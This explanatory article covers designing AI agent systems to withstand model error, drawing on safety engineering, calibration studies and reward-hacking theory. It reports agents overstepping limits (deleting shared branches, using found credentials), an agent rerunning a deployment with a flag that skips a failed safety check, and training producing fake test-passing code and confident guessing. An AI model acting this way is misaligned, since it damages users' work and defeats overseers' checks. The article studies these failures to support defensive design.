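# Designing AI systems to withstand a model that is outdated, overconfident, sycophantic or wrongly rewarded

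## The design principle and its origins in safety engineering

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks by taking actions such as editing files, running commands, sending messages or changing database records. Some of these actions will be wrong because the underlying AI model misread a request, relied on outdated facts or guessed. Developers can make wrong actions rarer by building a better model. They can also assume that the model will sometimes be wrong and design the system to make dangerous actions hard to take and errors recoverable, so that safety does not depend on the model judging well every time.

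Engineers of office software, operating systems and radiation machines reached versions of this principle decades before anyone built AI agents of the present kind.

### A coding agent at work

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about the company's coding agent, describes an incident in which a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a program's source code, and copies may exist both on a programmer's own computer and on a server the team shares. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, wrote a search pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the local copies.

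The *model* in this story is the trained network, which on its own can only take in the request as text and produce text in reply. The *harness* is the ordinary software around the model. It assembles the model's input (the request, a list of available tools and the results so far), runs the actions the model proposes, which are called *tool calls*, and applies any checks the developers have built in. Here an early tool call listed the branches. The harness ran it and added the output to the model's input, and the model then proposed the deletion. A model that repeatedly chooses an action, receives the result and continues is an *agent*.

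The error was in how the model read four words. How much harm such a misreading does depends on facts outside the model, such as whether the agent's login permits deletion on the shared server, whether the harness runs the command at once or shows it to a person first, and whether the server keeps a copy of what it deletes. Anything that prevents, catches or repairs a harmful action is a *safeguard*. A login without deletion rights is an *enforced limit*, a safeguard that software outside the model applies whatever the model decides. An instruction that forbids deletion, by contrast, works only as long as the model follows it.

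Engineers also speak of an action's "blast radius", or *reach*, which is how much it can affect if it goes wrong. Deleting a local copy of a branch has a small reach, but deleting the branch from the server can erase several colleagues' work.

### Where the principle comes from

In 1983, Donald Norman, a psychologist who studied how people use machines, published a set of design rules based on an analysis of human error. He concentrated on slips, in which a person intends the right action but does another. *Preventing Error*, a university lecture on interface design (Moran, 2021), gives the example of someone who pours milk into a cup of coffee and then puts the coffee in the refrigerator. Training does not eliminate slips, and experts are more prone to them than novices, who more often go wrong by choosing a bad plan. Norman therefore wrote his rules for designers. One of them, as reproduced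 in O'Reilly's *Well-known User-Interface Design Rules*, is "People will make errors, so make the system insensitive to them."

Norman later gave more specific advice. In a passage from the revised *Design of Everyday Things*, he held that no single simple error should be able to cause widespread damage (Norman, 2015). Designers should look for the causes of error and reduce them, check actions against common sense, and help people discover and correct the errors that still occur. They should also let people reverse their actions, and make irreversible actions harder to take. Moran counts undo among the most powerful remedies for error but notes that nobody can undo a sent email.

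The agent that deleted the branches made what psychologists call a mistake, because it did what it intended but its plan was wrong. In a slip, as Norman uses the term, the person does something they didn't intend. A confirmation box that asks "are you sure?" can catch a slip, since the person sees at once that they didn't intend the action it describes. Someone with a mistaken plan will probably click "yes", and there is no reason to expect a model that has misread its instructions to do better. A way to restore the branches works for both slips and mistakes.

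Computer security supplied a second set of rules in 1975, when the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out eight design principles for protecting information in shared computers. Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, a system refuses access unless a rule explicitly grants it. They argued that this makes a designer's mistakes safer and easier to notice. If a list of permissions omits something harmless, the system refuses a legitimate request and somebody soon complains, but if a list of prohibitions omits something dangerous, the system allows it and the gap may go unnoticed in normal use. The same reasoning applies to the commands that a harness will run for an agent. If a developer leaves a command off a list of allowed commands, the agent stalls, whereas a developer who leaves one off a list of forbidden commands may discover the mistake only after the agent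 has run it.

Least privilege, another of the eight principles, requires every program and user to work with only the powers the job needs. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote mainly about people seeking unauthorized access, but the first benefit they claimed for least privilege was that it limits the damage from an accident or error. Under this principle, the coding agent would have a login that can only read the team's server and write to one branch.

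The Therac-25 shows what can happen when a manufacturer removes such protections. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) sold this radiation therapy machine from late 1982. It treated tumours with an electron beam or, for deeper tissue, with X-rays made from that beam, and a computer set up and supervised each treatment. The previous model, the Therac-20, also had a computer, but it had independent circuits that monitored the beam and mechanical interlocks that stopped the machine from running with unsafe settings. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, describe how AECL decided not to duplicate all of this hardware in the new machine and relied on software instead. Eleven Therac-25s went into use in the United States and Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six known accidents exposed patients to massive overdoses, causing deaths and serious injuries.

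AECL had little basis for its confidence. Its March 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors, on the ground that extensive testing had reduced them. The analysis gave a probability of 1 in 100 billion that the computer would select the wrong energy, and Leveson and Turner found no justification for the number. In February 1986 AECL told a clinic in Yakima, Washington, that the overdose it had reported was impossible. The following month a patient in Tyler, Texas, received an overdose. AECL again said this was impossible and suggested an electrical problem at the hospital. The hospital found no such problem and put the machine back into service on April 7, and a second overdose occurred there on April 11.

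The older Therac-20 contained the same software error that contributed to the Therac-25 deaths in Tyler, but it injured nobody because its interlocks blocked the consequences. The two machines differed in other ways too, so this is not a controlled experiment, but accident records seldom offer a closer comparison. Leveson and Turner concluded that safety is a property of the whole system in which software runs, not of the software alone.

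AECL also tried fixing faults as they were found. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, it blamed a small switch, changed the design and told users that the machine was now safer, but more overdoses followed. Leveson and Turner wrote, "There will always be another bug." In February 1987, AECL announced changes that included a hardware circuit that detects an unsafe level of radiation and shuts off the beam after a single pulse. Leveson and Turner explain that this circuit protects against a wide range of hardware failures and software errors, even ones that nobody has identified beforehand.

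In *The Therac-25*, Leveson (2017) looked back on the accidents after 30 years and drew a general rule from them: actions that bring a system into a safe state, or keep it there, should be easy, and actions that can lead to a hazard should be hard. She also reported that manufacturers of medical devices, aircraft and weapons were still often replacing hardware backups with software.

### Why a better model does not remove the need

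Suppose that a model gets each action right 99.9% of the time, and that its errors are independent, so that an error on one action makes an error on another neither more nor less likely. The chance that all of 1,000 actions are right is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, about 37%. The chance of at least one error is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

Cutting the error rate tenfold, to reach 99.99% reliability per action, lowers the chance of any error in 1,000 actions to about 10%, but over 10,000 actions the chance is again 63%. Keeping it to 1% over 1,000 actions requires about 99.999% reliability per action. A thousand actions is not many for a company. To test one of its safeguards on ordinary use, Anthropic sampled 10,000 tool calls from its employees' work.

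Real errors, however, are not independent. An agent that mistakes a production database, which customers depend on, for a test copy will make many wrong tool calls because of that one misunderstanding. If errors still average one per 1,000 actions but arrive ten at a time, only about one in ten runs of 1,000 actions will contain any errors, and that run will contain ten. When errors cluster like this, the 63% figure overstates how often a run goes wrong and doesn't show how badly.

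The average also covers very different kinds of action. A model could be right 99.9% of the time overall by being almost perfect on 98% of its actions and wrong one time in twenty on the remaining 2%. If the unfamiliar and consequential actions fall mostly into that 2%, the overall figure greatly overstates the model's reliability on them. However, many errors are harmless. For example, a misspelt file name produces an error message, and the agent tries again.

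Some errors have little to do with a model's skill. In another of Anthropic's incidents, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. That job could have been somebody else's. A better model might have asked which job the user meant, but it could not have worked that out from the request alone. Leveson makes a similar point about conventional software when she warns against confusing reliability with safety. She writes that nearly all accidents involving software came from flawed requirements, meaning that the program did what its specification called for but the specification had left something out.

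People also tend to use better models more. A company that cuts its agent's error rate to a tenth and then gives the agent ten times as much work can expect the same number of errors as before. If it also gives the agent more sensitive work, each error may do more harm.

### Counting the expected loss

A simple formula puts these quantities together:

expected loss = number of actions × chance that an action is dangerous × miss rate × loss per action × share not recovered

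The miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that a check lets through. The loss is the harm one dangerous action does if it takes effect and nobody repairs the damage. The share not recovered is the fraction of that harm that remains after repair.

In an example with invented figures, an agent performs 10,000 actions, of which ten (0.1%) are dangerous and would each cause $50,000 in damage. With no check and no means of recovery, the expected loss is $500,000. If a check misses 20% of dangerous actions, two get through, and if a recovery process then repairs 90% of the damage, the expected loss falls to 2 × $50,000 × 0.1 = $10,000. A 20% miss rate is plausible, since Anthropic measured 17% for its own automated check on a small set of real cases.

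| Term | Value in the illustration | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actions | 10,000 | Caps on the length of a run; stopping a run once somebody detects trouble |
| Chance that an action is dangerous | 0.1% | A better model; caution in the agent's own goals; enforced limits that put an action out of the agent's power |
| Miss rate | 20% (100% with no check) | Approval by a person or by an automated check |
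| Loss per action | $50,000 | Enforced limits that reduce the action's reach |
| Share not recovered | 10% (100% with no recovery) | Early detection; backups and other means of undoing |

Because the terms multiply, modest safeguards on two of them reduce the loss far more than either would alone. The check alone would have cut the loss to $100,000, and recovery alone would have cut it to $50,000. Together they cut it by a factor of fifty.

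The formula omits a check's false-block rate, the share of harmless actions it stops. At a rate of 1%, this check would interrupt the agent about 100 times over the 10,000 actions. People tend to switch off checks they find tiresome, which returns the miss rate to 100%.

Multiplying the terms is also valid only if they are independent. Suppose one of the ten dangerous actions is a message to customers, which nobody can take back, and the recovery process can undo the other nine completely. The average share not recovered is still 10%. But if the message is always one of the two actions that escape the check, the expected loss is $50,000, five times the figure in the illustration. An average loss of $50,000 per action can also mislead, because it could describe a thousand incidents of about that size, or 999 that cost nothing and one that costs $50 million and closes the company.

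Leveson objects to all such calculations. In every software-related accident she had investigated or read about over 30 years, managers had relied on a probability calculation to conclude that the accident could not happen. These calculations omit whatever is hard to quantify, and in her view nobody can assign a meaningful probability to a particular software flaw. She contrasts them with SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which bars probability forecasts from safety decisions and accepts only verifiable evidence. Before the programme began in 1963, the Navy lost a submarine every three years on average. In the following 54 years, it lost none that SUBSAFE covered. The programme did much else besides banning probabilities, so its record does not show how much the ban contributed. But her advice to design for the worst case is sound wherever the worst case is intolerable. The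 formula is still useful for comparing safeguards and finding the term that a design has neglected. For example, an agent with an excellent approval check and no backups has an obvious gap, whatever the exact numbers are.

### Four reasons for a dangerous action

The formula treats all dangerous actions alike, although they have different causes, and some safeguards depend on the cause. Anthropic distinguishes four.

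In *overeager behaviour* the agent understands the user's goal but goes further in pursuing it than the user would approve, for example by using a login credential it comes across or deleting something that stands in the way. Anthropic considers this hard to catch because each step looks like sensible problem-solving. In an *honest mistake* the agent misjudges what an action will affect, for example by treating a shared resource as a test resource or a colleague's branch as its own. *Planted instructions*, which security researchers call prompt injection, are commands that an attacker hides in a web page, file or tool output so that the agent follows them instead of the user's. A *misaligned model* pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote, at about the time of its Claude Opus 4.6 model, that it did not see this in practice, though it tested every release for it. A designer cannot assume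 that the same holds for other models or later ones.

The design principle mainly addresses overeager behaviour and honest mistakes. Anthropic tuned its automated check to these two problems because it had real examples of them. Common faults in models also tend to cause them. Outdated knowledge and misplaced confidence lead to honest mistakes. Overeager behaviour can come from training that rewards a measurable stand-in for what people want, such as finishing the task, and gives too little weight to how the agent finishes it.

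Many of the same safeguards help against planted instructions, since an attacker cannot delete the company's files through a login that lacks permission to delete them. But attackers search for gaps in the defences, while honest mistakes get through them only by chance, so a miss rate measured on mistakes is a poor guide to how many attacks will succeed. A misaligned model could search for gaps too. Saltzer and Schroeder made this distinction in 1975. They accepted that devices against accidental error are often essential, but left them out of their account of protection because a device that users can deliberately bypass does little to stop someone who wants to bypass it.

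The line is less sharp for AI agents than it was for human users. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an agent was deploying a new version of some software when a preliminary safety check failed, and it reran the command with an option that skips the check. Anthropic's automated check blocks such a retry because it could affect shared infrastructure. The agent's behavior can be explained without a hostile aim. A check that the agent can turn off is therefore a weak safeguard even against a model that is only trying to finish its task, and the option to skip it should be outside the agent's control.

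## Outdated knowledge and misplaced confidence

Many honest mistakes come from staleness, the reliance on information that was once true and has changed. A model may have learned a command that a software library has since dropped, or an agent may act on last week's note about a server that now does a different job. Staleness does little harm if the agent checks before it acts. But current models tend to state high confidence whether or not they are right, so their confidence is a poor guide to when they need to check.

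### Three kinds of staleness

A model learns from text collected up to a certain date, its *training cutoff*, and has no information about later events unless someone supplies it. The code it writes can therefore be out of date. Most programs use libraries, which are collections of ready-made code. When a library's maintainers want to withdraw a command, they usually mark it as deprecated, a warning to stop using it, and remove it in a later version. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) cites a test by Wang and colleagues in which models writing code for eight Python libraries used deprecated commands at rates of 25% to 38%. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) attributes these rates mainly to the age of the training data.

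Another benchmark, *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025), tests whether models can write code for a stated version of a library. According to *When LLMs Lag Behind*, leading models solved only 48% to 51% of its problems. Not all of those failures come from outdated knowledge, since the problems also test programming skill.

A newer model has a later cutoff, but libraries keep changing after it, and many companies run versions older than those best covered by its training data. A command that looks plausible may be missing from one version of a library or behave differently in it, so *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) tests generated programs by running them with both older and newer versions.

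If code calls a command that no longer exists, the program usually crashes and the agent tries something else. Outdated code that still runs is more dangerous. *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (2025) describes generated code that relies on abandoned packages, which no longer receive security fixes. Other code refers to components that have moved, and an attacker may be able to take over the old address.

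An agent's own notes can also become outdated. A model's input has a limited length, so agents on long jobs write notes to read in later sessions. Suppose that on Monday an agent records "db-2 is the test database, safe to wipe". On Wednesday a colleague moves the customer website onto db-2, and on Friday the agent reads its note and wipes the database. A later training cutoff would not have helped, because information about db-2 was never in the training data. The agent also didn't record when or how it learned that db-2 was safe to wipe, so nothing in the note suggests checking again.

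Information can become outdated even in the short time between a check and the action that depends on it. The agent that cleaned up old branches on a shared server, for example, might correctly find that nobody has touched a branch for a year, then spend ten minutes on other work before deleting it. If a colleague adds new work to the branch during those ten minutes, the agent deletes that work too, even though its check was correct when it ran. Security engineers call this a "time-of-check to time-of-use" error, and it is much older than AI agents. The software error behind the Therac-25 overdoses in Tyler was of this type. When an operator corrected the treatment settings within about eight seconds, while the machine was still positioning its magnets, the software did not register the correction.

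### Calibration and its measurement

*Calibration* is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain, and the same holds for every other percentage she uses. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) takes the forecasting definition from the statistician Philip Dawid.

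The usual measure is *expected calibration error* (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into groups by stated confidence and find the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of right answers. They then average the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × |average confidence − share right|)

The following figures are invented. An agent attempts 100 tasks and states how likely it is to have succeeded at each.

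| Stated confidence | Tasks | Successes | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 8 (40%) | 10 points | 0.2 × 10 = 2 |
| 70% | 30 | 15 (50%) | 20 points | 0.3 × 20 = 6 |
| 90% | 50 | 30 (60%) | 30 points | 0.5 × 30 = 15 |

The ECE is 0.23. The gaps are all in the direction of overconfidence, so the agent is also overconfident by 23 percentage points on average. Its predicted success rate is 76%, and its actual success rate is 53%.

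Confidence estimates can have a low ECE and still not be useful. An agent that answered "53%" for every task in the table would have an ECE of zero, but its estimates would not help anyone decide which results to check. Researchers therefore also measure *discrimination*, often with a score called AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means every success received a higher confidence than every failure, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The agent in the table scores 0.58.

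### Agents that judge their own work

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) argues that researchers should compare an agent's confidence with the final outcome of the whole task, because a long task can be completed in many valid ways and a single step is often neither right nor wrong in itself.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult repairs to real software. One agent attempted each repair. A second agent, built on the same model, estimated the chance of success before the attempt, during it, or after seeing the finished repair. The table gives the estimates made afterwards.

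| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate of success | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 |

Across all the models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks gave a 70% or higher chance of success. Estimates made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than those made after it, although the assessing agent had less information. The differences were too small to be statistically reliable, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking repair reassures the reviewer. For one failed repair, the estimate rose from 45% before the work to 82% after it.

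Claude's estimates during the work were no more informative. Its average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below its true success rate. The drop was similar on tasks that succeeded and tasks that failed, so a rule to stop the agent when its confidence fell would have stopped successful and failed runs at similar rates.

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs worked better. ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, at a little over twice the cost per task. For one failed repair, the ordinary reviewer estimated an 85% chance of success, while the bug-hunting reviewer found that a later step in the program would still drop the new data field and estimated 25%. For GPT, however, the prompt lowered estimates for good and bad repairs equally. A simple statistical correction of the original estimates brought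 GPT's ECE down to 0.01, but this kind of correction only makes the estimates accurate on average. It doesn't change how the tasks are ranked, so it can't show which repairs are broken.

These results come from 100 hard tasks and models available in early 2026. The reviewers could read the code but not run it, and a reviewer that can run tests has better evidence. An agent that always claims 75% confidence looks overconfident when it solves 25% of its tasks and calibrated when it solves 75%, so newer models that solve more tasks may show smaller gaps without being any better at recognizing their failures.

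Other researchers estimate confidence without relying on the number a model states. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, collect confidence signals throughout an agent's run and train a separate, simple predictor on them. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, use the model's internal activity and found that it predicted success better than measures based on the generated text. They tested three fairly small open models on Bash, SQL and Python tasks, so the result may not carry over to the largest models. Their method also requires access to a model's internals, which companies that rent a model over the internet usually lack.

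### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues trace part of the problem to the way developers build and grade models. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as the birthday of a person who isn't famous, follow no pattern, so the model can't work them out from other facts. Under simplified assumptions, Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should be expected to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

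Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests discourage this by giving one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model with a 10% chance of being right would average 0.1 points by guessing and zero by abstaining, so guessing is the better strategy whenever it has any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit. One of the nine was SWE-bench, which tests software repairs. An agent that reports it couldn't fix a bug gets the same score as one that submits a broken repair. Accuracy is thus a *proxy reward*, a measurable score that stands in for what people want.

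The same team published a peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in *Nature* in 2026. It compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, yet o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy.

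The proposed remedy is to charge for errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can expect

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

points from answering. This is greater than zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). A test designer who wants the model to answer only above a confidence threshold t must therefore set

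L = t/(1 − t).

At t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, at t = 0.75 it is 3 (the 2025 preprint misprints this as 2), and at t = 0.9 it is 9. With a 9-point penalty, a model that is 80% sure would lose a point on average by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1), while one that is 95% sure would gain half a point. Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to adopt such penalties and state them in each question, so that the model can adjust its caution to the penalty.

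Training experiments support the claim about incentives. In *TruthRL* (2025), right-or-wrong rewards quickly drove abstention almost to zero, whereas giving +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer preserved it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that right-or-wrong rewards can also worsen calibration. They had the model state its confidence in each answer and added a penalty based on the squared difference between that confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). This improved both accuracy and calibration.

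### Objections and later tests

A penalty that appears only in the instructions works less well than the formula suggests. The *Nature* article tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA with the scoring rule stated in each question. The models abstained more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. When the rule was equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four had negative scores and would have done better by answering nothing.

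Models responded even less in other tests. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) calls leading models effectively "penalty-blind" when the penalty is only in the prompt. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varied the penalty and, according to *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), found that abstention hardly changed. Differences in wording may explain part of the disagreement. The *Nature* test offered credit for abstaining instead of penalizing errors, and Zong and colleagues found in a separate experiment that models were far more sensitive to such credit than to penalties. However, a small check with penalties in the *Nature* study gave results similar to its main test, so it remains unclear how much the wording matters.

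In these tests, models that ignored the penalty scored better when the researchers took the models' stated confidence and applied the threshold themselves. Designers can have the harness do the same, since comparing a number with a threshold is simple arithmetic that it can do reliably, but the result still depends on how accurate the stated confidence is.

Developers can also build the penalty into training, but then they must choose its size in advance. *TIAR* (2026) shows that rewards of +1, 0 and −1 set the threshold at 50%, as the formula predicts. That threshold may suit trivia but is far too low for deleting a database. *Honesty over Accuracy* found that models trained with different penalties showed different levels of caution, but models trained for one fixed penalty outperformed a single model meant to adapt to all of them. An agent needs to be able to adapt, since it may read a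 file in one step and delete it in the next.

A model can also be too cautious. Early in training, it gets many questions wrong, so abstaining usually earns more reward than answering. *KARL* (2026) found that fixed rewards can then leave the model stuck abstaining before it has learned to answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining cut wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

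Kalai and colleagues concede that real users seldom state a confidence threshold and that the harm of an error depends on the situation. A wrong capacity limit for an elevator, for example, is worse than a wrong expansion of an acronym. A company that chooses its models by accuracy would reject a safeguard that reduces errors. In tests by Kalai and colleagues, the model wrote two answers to each question and abstained if they disagreed. This reduced Gemini 3 Pro's ordinary accuracy from 71% to 61%, but raised its score from 0.46 to 0.55 when the question stated a one-point penalty for errors.

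### What confident answers do to people

Overconfidence would matter less if people reliably discounted it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments that tested this with 3,132 participants. Everyone answered the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. Only some participants, chosen at random, had access to the model's advice.

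In Study 1a, participants could query the model directly. In the later studies, they saw wrong answers it had produced earlier, which appeared automatically in Study 4 and on request in the others. In Studies 2 to 4, some participants also earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. The table shows the share of questions that participants declined to answer without and with AI advice.

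| Study | Participants | No money at stake | Money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | 36% → 6% | – |
| 1b | 310 | 44% → 3% | – |
| 2 | 812 | 17% → 1% | 21% → 2% |
| 3 | 843 | 32% → 2% | 41% → 8% |
| 4 | 853 | 35% → 1% | 39% → 7% |

With no money at stake in Studies 2 to 4, people with AI advice answered more questions but got only 9.2% right, compared with 27.5% for people without it. Some of them must have abandoned an answer that would have been correct. In Study 2, participants' average confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 was 29.6 without advice and 75.9 with it. When money was at stake, the averages were 37.7 and 73.5. Paying people made them ask for advice less often and improved their accuracy when advice was available, but they still declined to answer far less often than people who had no advice.

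Accuracy fell partly because of the experiments' design, in which the advice was nearly always wrong, so the size of the fall is not an estimate of the effect of AI advice in general. Several newer models often got all but the hardest question right. The change in people's willingness to say "I don't know" is the more important result. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test whether this change is as large when the advice is usually right, and answering film trivia with ten-cent stakes is very different from approving an agent's work. Still, the experiments give designers reason to doubt that a person reading an agent's confident report will supply the caution the agent lacks.

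### What retrieval and web search can repair

Developers often respond to outdated training with *retrieval*, in which software finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's input. Web search is retrieval from the internet. Retrieval can supply facts newer than the training cutoff or too obscure for the model to have learned. *When LLMs Lag Behind* cites a gain of up to 13.5% in success on Rust programming commands that were new to the model.

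A model may still follow its older knowledge when the documentation it is given conflicts with it. *When LLMs Lag Behind* warns that supplying the correct documentation does not guarantee that the model will use it. In a case described in *GitChameleon 2.0*, a coding assistant with web search failed to find the right command for a mathematical function. The right command depended on the library version in use. A search may return a good page about the wrong version, and the most reliable place to find the version is the computer that will run the code.

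An agent that can search the web still has to recognize when it doesn't know something, because some answers, such as an unpublished birthday, can't be found. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) finds that right-or-wrong rewards fail to teach agents with web search when to abstain. Retrieval also does little for the other two kinds of staleness. A document the agent retrieved this morning is an old note by this afternoon, and public web pages don't record whether a company has moved its website onto db-2.

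### Consequences for design

An agent should read the current state of anything immediately before changing it, and the harness can enforce this by refusing a deletion unless a fresh reading comes first. The state could still change between the reading and the action, but a conditional command guards against this. In the branch example, the agent would ask the server to delete the branch only if its latest change is still the one the agent saw. The server checks and deletes in a single step, and refuses if a colleague has added work in the meantime. Many databases and online services accept such requests.

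Each stored fact should have a source, the date the agent learned it and an expiry date. How long a fact should last depends on how fast it changes and how much harm an outdated version could do. A company's main programming language might be good for a year, and the purpose of a server for a day. Once a fact expires, the harness can remove it from the model's input or mark it as unverified, so that the agent has to look it up again. Shorter lifetimes require more look-ups. A fact can also change before it expires, so the agent needs to check it again before a destructive action, even if it was stored recently.

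The model's stated confidence should never be enough to authorize an action. Under the penalty formula, if a wrong deletion does 999 times as much harm as a right one does good, the agent should delete only when it is more than 99.9% sure. To show with 95% assurance that its error rate at that level of confidence is below one in 1,000, a tester would need about 3,000 comparable cases in a row without an error. The agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested gave confidence estimates that were off by tens of percentage points on 100 tasks.

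When an agent reports that it is unsure, the harness can still pause it and ask a person, since a mistaken pause wastes only time. The harness should keep every other safeguard in place even when the agent reports high confidence. Where people need a confidence figure, Gradient Flow's *The biggest AI risks sit outside the model* recommends taking it from past accuracy instead of from the model. For example, the harness could report that the agent has completed 31 of its last 40 database migrations without a fault. The newsletter also suggests asking users to commit to a view before they see the model's recommendation, which may keep them from giving up their own judgment, as Marcoccia and colleagues saw people do.

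## Sycophancy and reward for the wrong thing

Grading that rewards guessing is one case of a wider problem. Training raises a proxy reward even when this does not further developers' actual goals. *Reward hacking* means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not serve the intended goal. *Sycophancy*, telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests, is a familiar result in chat assistants. The same kind of training can lead an agent to take harmful actions.

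### How a score comes to stand for a goal

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The scores are commonly based on human opinion. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. The developer trains a second network, called a reward model, to predict these choices. The reward model then scores new answers from the main model, and training makes the main model more likely to produce answers that score well.

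The designers want answers that help the user, and each step moves further from that goal. The raters record which answer looks better to them, and the reward model estimates which they would have preferred among answers that no rater has seen.

For programming and mathematics, developers often use an automatic check instead of raters. For example, a program might earn the reward if it passes a set of tests. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) points out that such checks are proxies too. Tests cover only part of what a program should do, and checks on mathematical answers usually ignore the intermediate steps.

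Suppose a coding task comes with three tests. A real solution passes them, but so does a fake that recognizes the three inputs and prints the expected outputs. On an easy task, 1,000 attempts might include 400 real solutions and 20 fakes, so about 5% of the rewarded attempts are fakes. On a hard task, the same model might produce 20 fakes but only one real solution. About 95% of the rewarded attempts are then fakes, and training makes faking more likely. These figures are invented, but they show how training on a harder task can make a rare trick common without any intention to cheat.

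The proxy reward and the true reward often rise together at first. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites experiments in which both rose until the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. Good results early in training are therefore weak evidence that a proxy will stay safe as training continues. The paper also cites a study by Pan and colleagues, who built proxy rewards for nine settings and found reward hacking in five.

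### When a proxy is safe to optimize

Skalse and colleagues ask when raising a proxy could make things worse. They compare *policies*, which are rules for choosing actions. A proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies A and B such that

proxy reward of A > proxy reward of B, but true reward of A < true reward of B.

If no such pair exists, the proxy is *unhackable*, and raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward.

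Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 point. If the robot just picks a set of rooms to clean, a proxy that gives a point each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer.

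A proxy that ignores differences in value can also be hackable. Suppose the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points to the owner, and the proxy gives 1 point for each. This proxy is still unhackable. But if the kitchen is worth 3 points, the proxy gives the attic and bedroom together a higher score (2 points) than the kitchen alone (1 point), although the owner values the two rooms at only 2.5 points.

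Even the proxy that ignored only the kitchen fails once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans just the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic on half of all days. The proxy prefers the first policy, giving it 1 point and the second 0.5, but the owner gets an average of 1.5 clean rooms a day from the second and only one from the first.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this failure is general. If every policy is allowed, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks all policies equally. This remains true when only policies that score close to the maximum are considered. If the set of policies is finite, however, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward.

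Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is strict. It counts a proxy as hackable even if training would never find the troublesome policy, and they stress that a hackable proxy does not guarantee hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a less strict definition used by Laidlaw and colleagues. It applies to a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, such as the model before training. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the reference policy. Developers need to know whether training made the model worse, and this definition is closer to that question.

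Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers must either prevent reward hacking by limiting the available policies or the amount of optimization, or stop relying on optimized rewards. An enforced limit on actions narrows the available policies and can remove some of the worst outcomes, but it does not make a proxy reward unhackable, because the model can still vary the probabilities of the remaining actions.

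### What happens to the things a proxy leaves out

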